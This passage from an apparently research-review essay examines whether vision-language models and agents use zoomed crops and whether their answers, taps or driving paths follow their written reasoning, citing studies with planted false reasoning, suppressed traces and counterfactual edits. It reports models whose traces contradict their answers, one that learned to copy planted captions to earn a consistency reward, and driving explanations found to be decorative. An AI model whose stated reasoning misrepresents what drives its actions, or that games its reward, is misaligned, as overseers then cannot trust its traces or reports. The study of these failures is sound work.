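The simplest remedy is to reward tool use. PyVision-RL adds a reward that encourages several turns of tool calls, and it also collects extra rollouts, then filters and ranks them. This can keep a model calling tools, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses the results. When Ma and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that involved a tool call, Qwen2.5-VL called tools more often. The calls corrected more wrong answers but also turned more correct answers into wrong ones.

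CodeV's training rewards useful crops instead:

reward = (weight × answer score) + (smaller weight × average crop score)

A judge model decides whether the crop provides useful evidence. It sees only the question and the crop, so CodeV cannot earn this reward with persuasive text. On V*, CodeV answered correctly and had a relevant crop on 68.0% of questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes. However, Zhao and colleagues' test suggests that CodeV learned to choose the right region much better than it learned to report what is there, which this reward doesn't teach.

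In *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the model judges each of its own crops under a separate prompt and adds the verdict, with reasons, to its context. It discards the crops it judges unhelpful. During reinforcement learning, the reward for tool use also depends on the share of helpful calls.

Before training its own model, FaithEyes added verdicts from a much larger model to DeepEyes and Thyme without retraining either. Thyme improved on all six benchmarks, including a rise from 82.7% to 85.8% on V*. DeepEyes rose from 84.3% to 86.2% on V* but fell from 70.4% to 68.1% on HR-Bench 8K. The larger model's reasons may have contained hints about the answer, so these gains do not show how well a model can judge itself. DeepEyes claims to see the target in almost every crop, so it would be a poor judge of its own crops. The FaithEyes model receives supervised training in judging before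 reinforcement learning begins.

Zhao and colleagues changed the training questions instead. Their explanation for unused crops is that models train on many questions they can answer without zooming, and that the number of such questions grows as the models improve. In training FaithTwI, they kept only questions that passed this test for the current model:

accuracy with the correct crop supplied − accuracy with the full picture alone ≥ a set threshold

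During training, the model also received a small reward for answering correctly without the tool when it could do so reliably. FaithTwI scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with its tool and 71.5% without it, so access to the tool helped. A version trained and tested without tools scored 70.6%.

The data selection contributed less to accurate reporting than the paper's title suggests. Without the selection and the reward for direct answers, the model was still right 91.9% of the time about whether the target was in the crop, compared with 94.5% for the full method. Without the initial fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it was right 51.9% of the time. Some of those examples showed a model recovering from a crop that had missed the target, which is very close to what the test measures. The selection mattered more for accuracy on very large images and for preventing interaction collapse when direct answers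 earned extra reward.

### Does rewarding only the outcome cause the problem?

Wang and colleagues suspect that outcome-only reinforcement learning is responsible. Under it, a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the model used its crop, and unnecessary calls carry no penalty. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested finished models and did not vary the training.

An outcome reward permits a model to ignore its crops, but in existing training experiments the starting model, the questions and any bonus for calling the tool also seem to influence whether it does. With an accuracy-only reward, Hou and colleagues' model drifted towards answering without tools, which led to missing calls more than empty ones. DeepEyes, the clearest example of empty calls, was also trained with a bonus for zooming, which did not require it to use what the crop showed. The version of FaithTwI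 without data selection or the reward for direct answers was rewarded only for correct answers and formatting, but it kept calling the tool and usually reported accurately what its crops showed.

To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to train several copies of one model on the same data with the same tool, varying only the reward. One copy would earn reward only for right answers, another would get a bonus for any tool call, and a third would get a bonus only for crops that helped, perhaps as measured by VEG. They would repeat each run with several random seeds and apply the audit's tests at regular checkpoints.

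If the hypothesis is correct, the copy rewarded only for its answers should use its crops less and less, while the copy rewarded for helpful crops should not. If crop use fell at the same rate in both, the reward would not be the main cause. It would also help to test each copy on questions that need zooming and questions that don't. If crops went unused only on the latter, Zhao and colleagues' explanation would seem more plausible than the audit's.

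Ma and colleagues have already run part of this comparison. They tested one setup with no tool, one with an answer-only reward, and one with a bonus for successful calls. They measured which questions went from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, because of the calls, but they did not replace the crops at each checkpoint to see whether their content mattered.

The audit did not include closed models, so its percentages can't be reliably applied to them. With OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, for example, researchers cannot see the probabilities needed for VEG or replace the images that the built-in tools return. The random-crop test needs less access. Wang and colleagues point out that it works on any model if the researcher can control what the tool returns, so a developer could run it on a closed model connected to their own crop tool.

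## Whether the answer or action follows from the stated reasoning

Changing the crop that a tool returns shows whether the answer depends on the crop. Researchers can test written reasoning in a similar way, by suppressing it, planting a false start in it or deleting parts of it, and then checking how the answer responds. For agents, there is also the question of whether the action matches the reasoning, because a phone agent can write that it will tap one button and then tap a different one.

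In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao and colleagues (not the group behind FaithTwI) tested five models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning. The models are SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and a version of ViGoRL for spatial questions. Most test questions ask how many objects a picture contains or where they are.

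### Answering without reasoning

Zhao and colleagues suppressed reasoning by filling the model's reasoning section with a stock phrase announcing the final answer, so the model had only the answer left to write. The table shows results with normal reasoning and with reasoning suppressed. The last column gives the entropy of the answer.

| Model | CV-Bench accuracy | Spatial-MM accuracy, multi-step questions | V* accuracy | CV-Bench answer entropy |
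|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 78.1% → 76.8% | 54.4% → 60.5% | 59.2% → 62.3% | 10.86 → 11.51 |
| Video-R1 | 72.7% → 73.0% | 50.2% → 49.2% | 54.5% → 48.7% | 0.15 → 4.13 |
| Vision-R1 | 73.8% → 73.2% | 54.4% → 54.4% | 80.6% → 78.0% | 0.0003 → 0.04 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 77.0% → 77.5% | 58.3% → 59.6% | 63.4% → 63.4% | 0.02 → 1.14 |
| ViGoRL | 82.3% → 83.8% | 56.0% → 61.2% | 77.0% → 79.1% | 0.29 → 0.62 |

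Across the five main spatial tests, accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 such comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.25 points. ViGoRL did better without reasoning on all five tests.

The results on Spatial-MM's multi-step questions are the most surprising, because these questions require at least two steps of reasoning. Suppressing the reasoning raised SpaceR's score by 6 points and ViGoRL's by 5. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 61.2%, higher than any of the five trained models did while reasoning. However, the set has only about 310 questions, so SpaceR's gain amounts to 19 questions.

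Reasoning mattered more for some models on detailed photographs. Without reasoning, Video-R1 scored 5.8 points lower on V* and VLAA-Thinker scored 6.4 points lower on MME-RealWorld-Lite, but Vision-R1 scored 4.2 points higher on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

Entropy rose in every comparison that Zhao and colleagues report, even where accuracy improved. One likely reason is that a trace usually ends by stating its conclusion. Once the model has written that the answer is B, it is nearly certain to write B next, just as the card-playing agent was almost certain to take an action once it had named that action in its thought. The model's confidence after reasoning may therefore come largely from repeating its own text. SpaceR's entropy is hard to interpret because it is above 10, which is far too high for a choice between a few options.

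These results show that the models can often answer such questions without a trace, perhaps by reading the answer directly from the picture. A model may still take its answer from the trace when it writes one.

### Planting a false start

To test whether the model's answer follows from its stated reasoning, Zhao and colleagues wrote the start of the reasoning themselves and had the model continue it. The inserted text restated the question and asserted a wrong option, for instance that a cat is to the left of a sofa when it isn't. In another test, they presented the same kind of false claim as a caption before the question.

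Both kinds of false text lowered accuracy substantially. The text's content, not just its presence, caused the drop, since the caption "This is an image." made little difference and a true caption raised accuracy. Adding "But I think" after the false start recovered some of the loss. Accuracy usually fell further when Zhao and colleagues added "I'm not sure" as an option, so the models were not simply unsure.

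In this test, a model that continues the false text may still give the right answer, which contradicts its trace, or it may give the wrong answer that follows from the text. To be both right and consistent, it has to correct the text before answering.

In one example, SpaceR's answer was correct but contradicted its trace. The false start placed some yellow apples at the top of a picture. SpaceR continued from there and concluded that the apples were at the top, but then correctly answered "bottom right".

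Vision-R1 sometimes corrected itself. In one case, after a false start about a boat being far from some potted plants, it wrote "Wait, no, wait. Let me check again" and reached the right answer. But it checked by quoting a description of the picture that it had not been given, so even this correction seems more like checking a caption than looking at the image.

The models that best resisted the false text were also the most inconsistent, even without it. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model's initial confidence in the right option predicted which questions it would still answer correctly after false text was inserted. They measured this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for a predictor no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The AUROC was 0.95 for SpaceR, but only 0.64 for Vision-R1 and 0.61 for VLAA-Thinker. SpaceR's answers seem to depend mostly on its initial interpretation of the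 picture, while the other two models' answers seem to depend more on the inserted text.

This makes a high consistency score ambiguous. VLAA-Thinker's text influences its answers more than SpaceR's does. Someone reading the trace would want that influence, but it also makes the model easier to mislead. The inserted text is also not the model's own, and a model might rightly disregard a clumsy sentence it would never have written while still relying on its own reasoning.

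A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each trace agreed with its answer. To check the judge, eight people labelled 600 responses from SpaceR and ViGoRL to normal prompts and false starts, with three people per response. The human majority labelled 29% of the responses inconsistent, while the judge labelled 35%. About a fifth of the responses that the judge flagged looked consistent to the human majority, so the judge somewhat overcounts inconsistency. But the human labels confirm that the problem exists, and people can recognise it reliably, since all three labellers agreed on 92% of the responses.

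Results can change when the answer is a location instead of a letter. In a smaller test, models had to draw a box around an object described in words, and false opening text placed the object on the wrong side of the picture. SpaceR, which resisted false text best on multiple-choice questions, was the most vulnerable here. The overlap between its box and the correct one fell by 80%, compared with 22% for VLAA-Thinker. But SpaceR's boxes moved in the suggested direction only 45% of the time, so the false text may have disrupted its output more than steered it.

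### Accuracy rises while consistency falls

To find out what reinforcement learning does to consistency, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves, using GRPO. A response earned 0.1 for the right format alone and 1 if its answer was also correct. They compared three sets of training data:

- 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions.
- The same questions with 2,100 geometry problems added.
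- All of these, with extra text added to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. The extra text was a true caption, a false caption, a true start to the reasoning or a false one, each equally often.

Accuracy generally rose during training, and adding geometry problems raised it further on most tests. But answers generally became less consistent with the reasoning traces, even on ordinary questions with no planted text. Adding geometry problems did not prevent this decline, although solving them often depends on explicit reasoning.

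Training with the extra text made the model much better at ignoring false captions, bringing its accuracy close to normal. It helped less with false starts. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models learn to continue any reasoning they are given but treat a caption as optional background. Consistency still declined gradually.

An outcome reward can produce this drift directly. Suppose a model misreads the picture in its trace. It earns 0.1 if it follows the trace to the wrong answer, but 1 if it contradicts the trace and gives the right answer, so training reinforces the contradiction.

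The main weakness of these experiments is that results sometimes varied more between random seeds than between datasets. The general decline in consistency is therefore more trustworthy than the ranking of the three runs.

### Rewarding consistency

To address this, Zhao and colleagues gave credit for a right answer only if the trace supported it, again using a Qwen3 model as judge. This largely closed the gap between accuracy and consistency, and on ordinary questions the share of answers that were both right and consistent generally rose.

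The consistency reward stopped working when they combined it with the extra captions and reasoning. Training became unstable, and the model learned to copy whatever text it was given. One picture showed carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, with a caption that mislabeled them as celery sticks. The model repeated the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". A model trained on the same data without the consistency reward wrote its own description of the picture and answered correctly. In another case, the model trained for consistency answered "right" to a yes-or-no question about whether someone was standing on the right.

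Copying the added text can get a higher reward than examining the picture when answers must be consistent as well as accurate. Half of the added texts are true, so a model that always copies them is right and consistent about 50% of the time. Suppose a model that examines the picture is right 70% of the time, and 70% of its right answers agree with its trace. If only accuracy counts, examining the picture gets an average reward of 0.70 and copying gets 0.50. If the answer must also be consistent, examining the picture gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, slightly less than copying. Copying is also easier to learn.

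The calculation suggests that a consistency reward works better when the model already reasons fairly consistently. If 90% of the model's correct answers agreed with its trace, looking would earn a reward of 0.63 and training would no longer favor copying. Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude that the base model must first be able to distinguish sound reasoning from unsound reasoning.

### Closed models

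Zhao and colleagues also tested o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four lost less accuracy than the open models when given false text, and their traces matched their answers much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest, was the most accurate and the hardest to mislead. All four have since been superseded, so the size of the gap may have changed.

These models still made mistakes, but their stated reasoning often showed why. Given a picture of four bananas with a caption stating that there were none, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four, noted the contradiction, treated the caption as a premise and wrongly answered zero. On a similar question about cats, the same model relied on the picture instead.

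The comparison with open models is not quite fair. Researchers cannot insert text into a closed model's reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues put the false start in the prompt and told the model to continue from it. They also judged traces in the visible reply, which these models write after reasoning that users cannot fully see. A model that has already reached an answer can easily write an explanation that agrees with it, so high consistency in such a reply is weaker evidence that the written reasoning produced the answer.

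### Deleting one step at a time

The strongest evidence on the other side seems to come from text-only tasks. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had 16 models write out their reasoning. They then deleted one sentence and put the rest into a new prompt with the original question. A sentence counted as necessary if deleting it changed the answer, and as sufficient if the model could recover the original answer from that sentence alone.

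| Model | Film reviews: necessary | Film reviews: sufficient | School mathematics: necessary | School mathematics: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

For o4-mini, 74–88% of sentences were necessary on five of the six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on the sixth, medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the strongest predictor of genuine reasoning. This seems to contradict the decline in consistency that Zhao and colleagues observed.

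The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. In the film-review task, the model only has to decide whether a review is positive or negative, and the review stays in the prompt. Guessing would recover the original answer about half the time, yet o4-mini supposedly recovered it in 1.6% of cases. Reordering the same sentences also changed its answer 91% of the time. More likely, many replies were empty or unreadable and the scoring program counted them as changed answers. The paper describes fixing a similar error, in which a program misread Claude Opus's answers about news topics. The correction reduced the measured share of necessary sentences from 73% to 3.5%. Someone should check o4-mini's raw replies before relying on the 74–88% figure.

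The low figures for other models also need careful interpretation, because the question remains in the prompt and a model can solve the problem again without the missing sentence. Two independent lines of reasoning would be enough to explain GPT-5.4's 0.1%, not the 1,000 or more that Basu and Chakraborty argue it would need, because deleting a sentence from one would leave the other intact.

In their tests, Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when it answered directly and 96% when it reasoned first, yet only 1.4% of its sentences were individually necessary. A model can therefore need its reasoning as a whole even if it can do without any single sentence, so deleting one step and suppressing all reasoning can give opposite results for the same model.

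The kind of task also matters. Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with mixed signals, such as bad acting and a beautiful story. On these, 28–35% of the reasoning sentences were necessary for three models that otherwise seemed to make little use of their reasoning, compared with 3–18% when there was a single clear signal. Many of the spatial questions that Zhao and colleagues used resemble the single-signal case, because one good look at the picture is enough to answer them.

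None of the six text tasks includes an image, so the figures do not apply directly to vision-language agents. The closest visual evidence comes from Fan and colleagues' swapped-picture experiments, in which models relied on what they had written about a picture. But in those experiments the text contradicted the picture. When the two agree, the model can recover a deleted observation by looking at the picture again, so the observation would appear unnecessary in the same test.

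There is also evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning makes text-only reasoning more faithful. Basu and Chakraborty themselves cite work by Han and colleagues, in which rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also saw faithfulness decline in vision-language models.

### Phone agents that write one thing and do another

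An agent's reasoning can be right while its action is wrong, or the reverse. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of mismatch in agents that operate phones from screenshots. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning and then taps, scrolls or types. A separate model reads the reasoning, looks at the screen and works out which action the reasoning implies. Dong and colleagues then compare both the implied action and the agent's actual action with the correct one.

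An execution gap is a step where the reasoning implies the correct action but the agent does something else. A reasoning gap is a step where the agent acts correctly although its reasoning implies another action. The table gives the share of all steps with each gap for three of the six agents, on three datasets of phone tasks. The last column shows how often the model that read the reasoning disagreed with human labels in a sample.

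| Agent | Dataset | Execution gap | Reasoning gap | Evaluator's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | AITZ | 3.5% | 9.4% | 22.6% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | CAGUI | 2.3% | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | AndroidControl | 8.7% | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AITZ | 11.9% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | CAGUI | 15.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidControl | 5.5% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
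| GUI-Owl-7B | AITZ | 10.3% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | CAGUI | 21.8% | 2.9% | 21.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | AndroidControl | 12.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

Execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps in 14 of 18 comparisons across all six agents. The largest execution gap was on CAGUI, a set of Chinese apps, where GUI-Owl-7B's reasoning implied the correct action in 80% of steps, but the agent took a different action in more than a quarter of those steps. Dong and colleagues think that agents often identify the right action but struggle to find the right place on an unfamiliar screen. AgentCPM-GUI, which had been trained on Chinese apps, showed the opposite pattern. It acted correctly more often, but sometimes its reasoning implied a different action, so it may have learned to choose actions directly from the screen.

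The evaluator's mistakes make the smaller gaps uncertain. If it misreads sound reasoning before a correct action, the step counts as a reasoning gap. Its error rate is higher than every reasoning gap in the table, so some of these gaps could be mostly evaluator errors. The execution gaps of UI-TARS on CAGUI and GUI-Owl on AndroidControl are more convincing because they clearly exceed that rate.

Some mismatches also matter less than others. In one example, an agent looking for podcasts wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, then used the phone's own back function. Dong and colleagues counted this step as a reasoning gap, although the action was correct and the user would probably not have noticed a difference.

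On the other hand, the method misses some real contradictions. If an agent's reasoning implies one wrong action and it takes a different wrong action, the step counts only as "both wrong". Comparing the reasoning directly with the action would catch these cases.

Dong and colleagues compared UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters and report that both gaps shrank with size, though the largest models still had execution gaps above 10%. This does not quite fit their main results, where the 7-billion-parameter versions had execution gaps of about 9% on the same dataset.

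A mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action can be a useful sign that the action is wrong. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) had judge models infer an action from each reasoning trace 32 times and took the most frequent result. The agent's action was correct 73.7% of the time when it matched the inferred action, and 18.3% of the time when it did not. In a sample of 108 mismatches, 61% involved the wrong type of action, such as scrolling instead of tapping, and 37% involved the wrong target.

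Inconsistency may not cause these errors, since a confusing screen could produce both. Also, if the trace implies the only correct action, any other action is wrong by definition. But the check doesn't require knowing the correct action in advance. A phone could therefore run it before a purchase and ask the user to confirm if the reasoning and the tap disagree.

### Training a car to do what it writes

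In driving, the action is a path through space, so comparing it with written reasoning takes an extra step. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which is a VLM extended to produce motion. The model receives camera images and the car's recent movements, writes a short explanation, and predicts the car's path over roughly the next six seconds.

Training first taught the model to imitate explanations paired with recorded driving. In one case after this stage, the model wrote that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the path it produced stopped halfway and never moved on. To reduce such contradictions, the developers added a consistency reward:

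1. A program converts the predicted path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left.
2. It extracts the intended behaviour from the written explanation.
3. If the two match in both speed and steering, the reward is 1. If they do not match, or the program cannot interpret the explanation, the reward is 0.

A separate reward came from a large reasoning model that graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation. The table shows the results as the developers added the rewards one after another to a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

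| Training | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Average error of path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning added | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reward for consistency added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reward for safety added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding good explanations improved them a lot but made them agree less with the car's path. This shows that text can improve by a judge's standards while becoming less informative about what the agent will do. Adding the consistency reward reversed the decline in agreement and also made the predicted path more accurate.

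The *Alpamayo-R1* experiment went better than Zhao and colleagues' attempt to combine rewards, perhaps because the car received no misleading text to copy. Zhao and colleagues also withheld all credit for correctness if the trace and answer disagreed, whereas *Alpamayo-R1* treats consistency as one reward among several.

However, the consistency score in the table measures the same agreement that the reward encouraged, so we would expect it to rise. The model can earn the reward by making its path follow its text, or by learning to write text that describes the path it was going to take anyway. The second is easy for common manoeuvres, because an explanation about keeping the lane and holding a steady speed will match much ordinary driving, whether or not it influenced the car.

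### Agreement without dependence

A stricter test is to change the explanation and check whether the predicted path changes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) ran this test on AlpaMayo-1.5, a later model in the same family, and on OpenREAD, another driving model. For the same scene, it inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The predicted paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent movements. Removing the explanation also made little difference. The explanation had no measurable influence on AlpaMayo-1.5 in any condition and a small influence on OpenREAD when it had no camera images.

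The paper concludes that the explanations are functionally decorative. Because the test changes the text itself, it provides much stronger evidence about these two models than a consistency score could. It does not directly assess the Alpamayo-R1 models in the table, but it shows why their high consistency does not establish that their actions follow from their stated reasoning.

In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version trained without explanations. Developers attribute such benefits to reasoning, but if the explanation doesn't affect the path when the car is driving, the benefit may come from training on the explanations instead. For example, learning to explain why a driver braked could teach the shared network to notice pedestrians.

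*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, gives two reasons why a model's path might not depend on its written explanation. In some designs, the model produces the explanation and the path separately from the same visual features, partly because long explanations are too slow for real-time driving. In others, the path could depend on the explanation, but predicting the path directly from the image is easier, so training favours that shortcut. Alpamayo-R1 is of the second kind, because the part that produces its path has access to the explanation but also to the images and the car's recent movements.

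How much dependence should we want? *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) proposes a demanding standard, in which the observation affects the action only through the trace. If o is the observation, z₁ to zₖ are the steps of the trace and a is the action, the probabilities form a chain:

P(z₁, …, zₖ, a | o) = P(z₁ | o) × P(z₂ | z₁) × … × P(a | zₖ)

The last term does not contain o, so the image cannot affect the action once the trace is complete. If someone edits the trace to specify a right turn, the car must turn right, even if the image shows that it should stay in its lane.

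This would make the trace a complete guide to the action, but the car would drive poorly. A sentence about passing a parked van on the left cannot specify every small movement of the steering wheel, so the car still needs the image to follow the plan. A car that obeyed any edited sentence would also be dangerous if the sentence were wrong. A more sensible standard would be that the trace determines the manoeuvre, the image determines the details, and the car can override a clearly unsafe plan.

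This weakens the evidence from contradictory explanations a little. If the road is clear, a car is right to ignore a false instruction to brake hard, just as SpaceR was right to ignore the false claim about the apples. A car that ignores absurd instructions might still follow a reasonable plan of its own.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a test that avoids inserting false text. It removes an object mentioned in the model's reasoning from the picture, then has the model generate both its reasoning and its path again. Suppose the model wrote that it was braking for a pedestrian. If the car no longer brakes once the pedestrian is removed, the pedestrian probably influenced the action. If the new explanation omits the pedestrian but the car brakes as before, the original explanation was probably wrong about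 the cause. Even when the car stops braking, the pedestrian could have affected the text and the path separately.

Researchers could test the written reasoning more fairly by using scenes with two acceptable actions. For example, a car behind a parked van might safely wait or pass it, and a Sokoban board might have two equally short solutions. They would edit the trace from one good plan to the other and leave the image unchanged. The agent would have no reason to reject the new plan, so if it still followed the old one, its written reasoning was probably not guiding its choice.

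## What changes inside the model

Swapping an image or editing a trace shows what an answer depends on, but not how reinforcement learning changed the model. Training could improve the model's visual perception, its reasoning, or its use of visual information when it reasons. Any of these would raise the same benchmark score, but the difference matters to someone reading the trace. If only the reasoning improves, the model will misread a Sokoban board as often as before, and the reasoning it bases on the misreading will be more convincing.

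### Scoring sight and reasoning separately

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, studied three public training recipes for Qwen vision-language models. Each recipe applies supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and its developers released the model from each stage. Li and colleagues measured three abilities:

- **Vision:** the share of general questions that the model answers correctly with the picture but wrongly with a black image.
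- **Link:** the share of mathematics questions that it answers correctly both from the picture and from a written description of it.
- **Reasoning:** the share of text-only mathematics problems that it solves.

The table shows the scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Recipe | Vision | Link | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
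| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Only the link score rose in all three recipes. The vision score fell in two, but those models don't necessarily see less well. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the picture, and 20 of those with a black image too. Its vision score is the difference, 40. If training raises these figures to 64 and 28, the score falls to 36, although the model now answers more questions correctly with the picture.

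The link score has a similar weakness. Both versions of each question require mathematics, so a model that only became better at algebra could score higher.

### Taking the models apart

Li and colleagues call their method a Frankenstein-style analysis because they take models apart and reassemble them. The language part of the model has 28 layers, which the tokens pass through in order. The researchers divided these layers into early (0–9), middle (10–18) and late (19–27).

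They first located where Qwen2.5-VL-7B performs different functions before the extra training. For vision, they made pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the number of objects. They then replaced the internal values for one image with those for the other at a chosen layer. If the answer changed, the model was still taking that detail from the image at that depth. Recognising an object depended mostly on early layers, while counting, reading text and locating objects also drew on middle layers.

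To test reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while the model solved text-only mathematics problems. Skipping late layers did the most damage. However, late layers also help turn a result into words, so skipping one could spoil the answer without disturbing the reasoning. Skipping the same layers while the model copies a number would help separate these effects. Even then, if skipping layer 22 damaged the reasoning, we would not know which step of an argument the model carries out there.

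Li and colleagues compared weights before and after training and found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both changed the middle layers most. In the middle and late layers, reinforcement learning concentrated its changes in fewer independent directions than fine-tuning did, though the comparison doesn't show what those changes do.

They then built hybrids by copying groups of layers from the model after reinforcement learning into its earlier version. Copying the middle and late layers raised the link score by 3–5 points and the reasoning score by 1–4, depending on the recipe. The vision score changed by −5, −7 and +2 points across the three recipes. No other combination improved both the link and reasoning scores in all three.

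Some hybrids don't fit this pattern. In MMR1, copying only the early layers raised the reasoning score from 60 to 79, although the complete model after reinforcement learning scored 62. Such a large jump from copying a third of the layers suggests that the scores are noisy or that mixing layers has unpredictable effects. Every score is a whole number, which would fit a test of about 100 questions. With that many questions, each score would have a standard error of 4–5 points, about as large as most of the differences.

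Finally, they repeated reinforcement learning for OpenMMReasoner while preventing one group of layers from changing.

| Model | Vision | Link | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| All layers free to change | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

The same starting model scored 78 on reasoning in the merging experiment and 26 here, so the test settings probably differed. In Li and colleagues' own results, reasoning still rose by the full 8 points when the late layers were frozen, and the link score rose by 6 of 8. This contradicts their conclusion that the gains require changes to those layers. Training can apparently produce much the same gains by changing whichever layers are left unfrozen.

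Freezing the early layers lowered none of the three scores, so the gains do not require changes to the layers that do the simplest visual processing. But the analysis does not rule out that training improved the model's vision. Middle layers also handle counting and locating, and freezing them left the vision score 8 points lower than when all layers could change. Li and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning improved the vision encoder, the part that turns pixels into tokens, more than fine-tuning did.

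### Training without the right pictures

If reinforcement learning works by teaching a model to use images, it should fail when the training images are missing. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026), using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on blank images, on random images from the dataset, and on the correct images with the problem text removed. They tested every copy on four mathematics benchmarks with normal images and text.

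The table shows how many points each model gained on average over its untrained version.

| Model | Training data | Gain with real images | Gain with blank images | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Geometry3K | 5.0 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 3B | MMR1-V0 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 83% |
| 3B | CLEVR | 3.5 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 7B | Geometry3K | 2.6 | 2.3 | 86% |
| 7B | MMR1-V0 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 88% |
| 7B | CLEVR | 1.0 | 1.5 | 142% |

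On Geometry3K, the 3B model achieved 54% of its normal gain with random images. The 7B model gained more with random images (3.3 points) than with the correct ones (2.6 points).

A model given blank images can still earn rewards, because it sometimes reaches the right answer from the text or by luck. The untrained 7B model answered 9.7% of Geometry3K problems correctly with blank images. If every attempt had a 9.7% chance of being right, about 40% of groups of five attempts would contain at least one right answer, and GRPO could learn from those groups.

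Models trained on blank images did not clearly do better than normally trained ones when the test images were also blank (25.5% versus 26.1% for the 3B model, and 31.5% versus 30.7% for the 7B model). This counts against one possible explanation, that the models learned to invent missing pictures.

The models still used images after training. The normally trained 7B model scored 53.5% with real test images and 30.7% with blank ones, even though it had hardly needed images to improve during training.

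The blank-image tests also show how much of the improvement depended on seeing the picture. Normal training on Geometry3K raised the 3B model's score by 5.0 points with real test images and 2.3 with blank ones, so 2.7 points of the gain required the picture. After training on blank images, only 0.9 points did. For the 7B model, the same difference was 1.2 points after normal training and −0.1 after training on blank images. The models therefore seem to learn something visual from real pictures, but these differences are small and come from single scores.

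Zhang and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning that the language model already had. Results on MathVerse, which presents problems with different amounts of text, fit this explanation. The normally trained 7B model gained 5.0 points on the version with the most text, and 0.8–1.9 points on three versions that rely more on the picture. But the gains could also come from the models learning to finish their answers properly or to choose their most likely answer more often. Training another copy with random rewards would help show how much of the gain comes from these changes.

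The training questions may be part of the problem. For *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini only the text of questions from a popular collection about videos and images, and it answered 30.9% correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored up to 6.2 points higher on video tests when trained on the other 69.1% than when trained on the full collection. The removed questions may also have been easier, which could explain part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning can improve a model's use of images when the questions require them. In the card-game experiment by Chu and colleagues, a penalty for misreading cards likewise accompanied better card recognition.

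### Failing to see and failing to use what was seen

A model can describe an image wrongly because it failed to detect something or because it detected it and then wrote something else. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures with a spot-the-difference task. They made 3,000 pairs of photographs by recolouring, removing or moving an object, and people checked the edits. General knowledge is little help in this task, since knowing what an ordinary kitchen looks like doesn't reveal which cup someone has removed.

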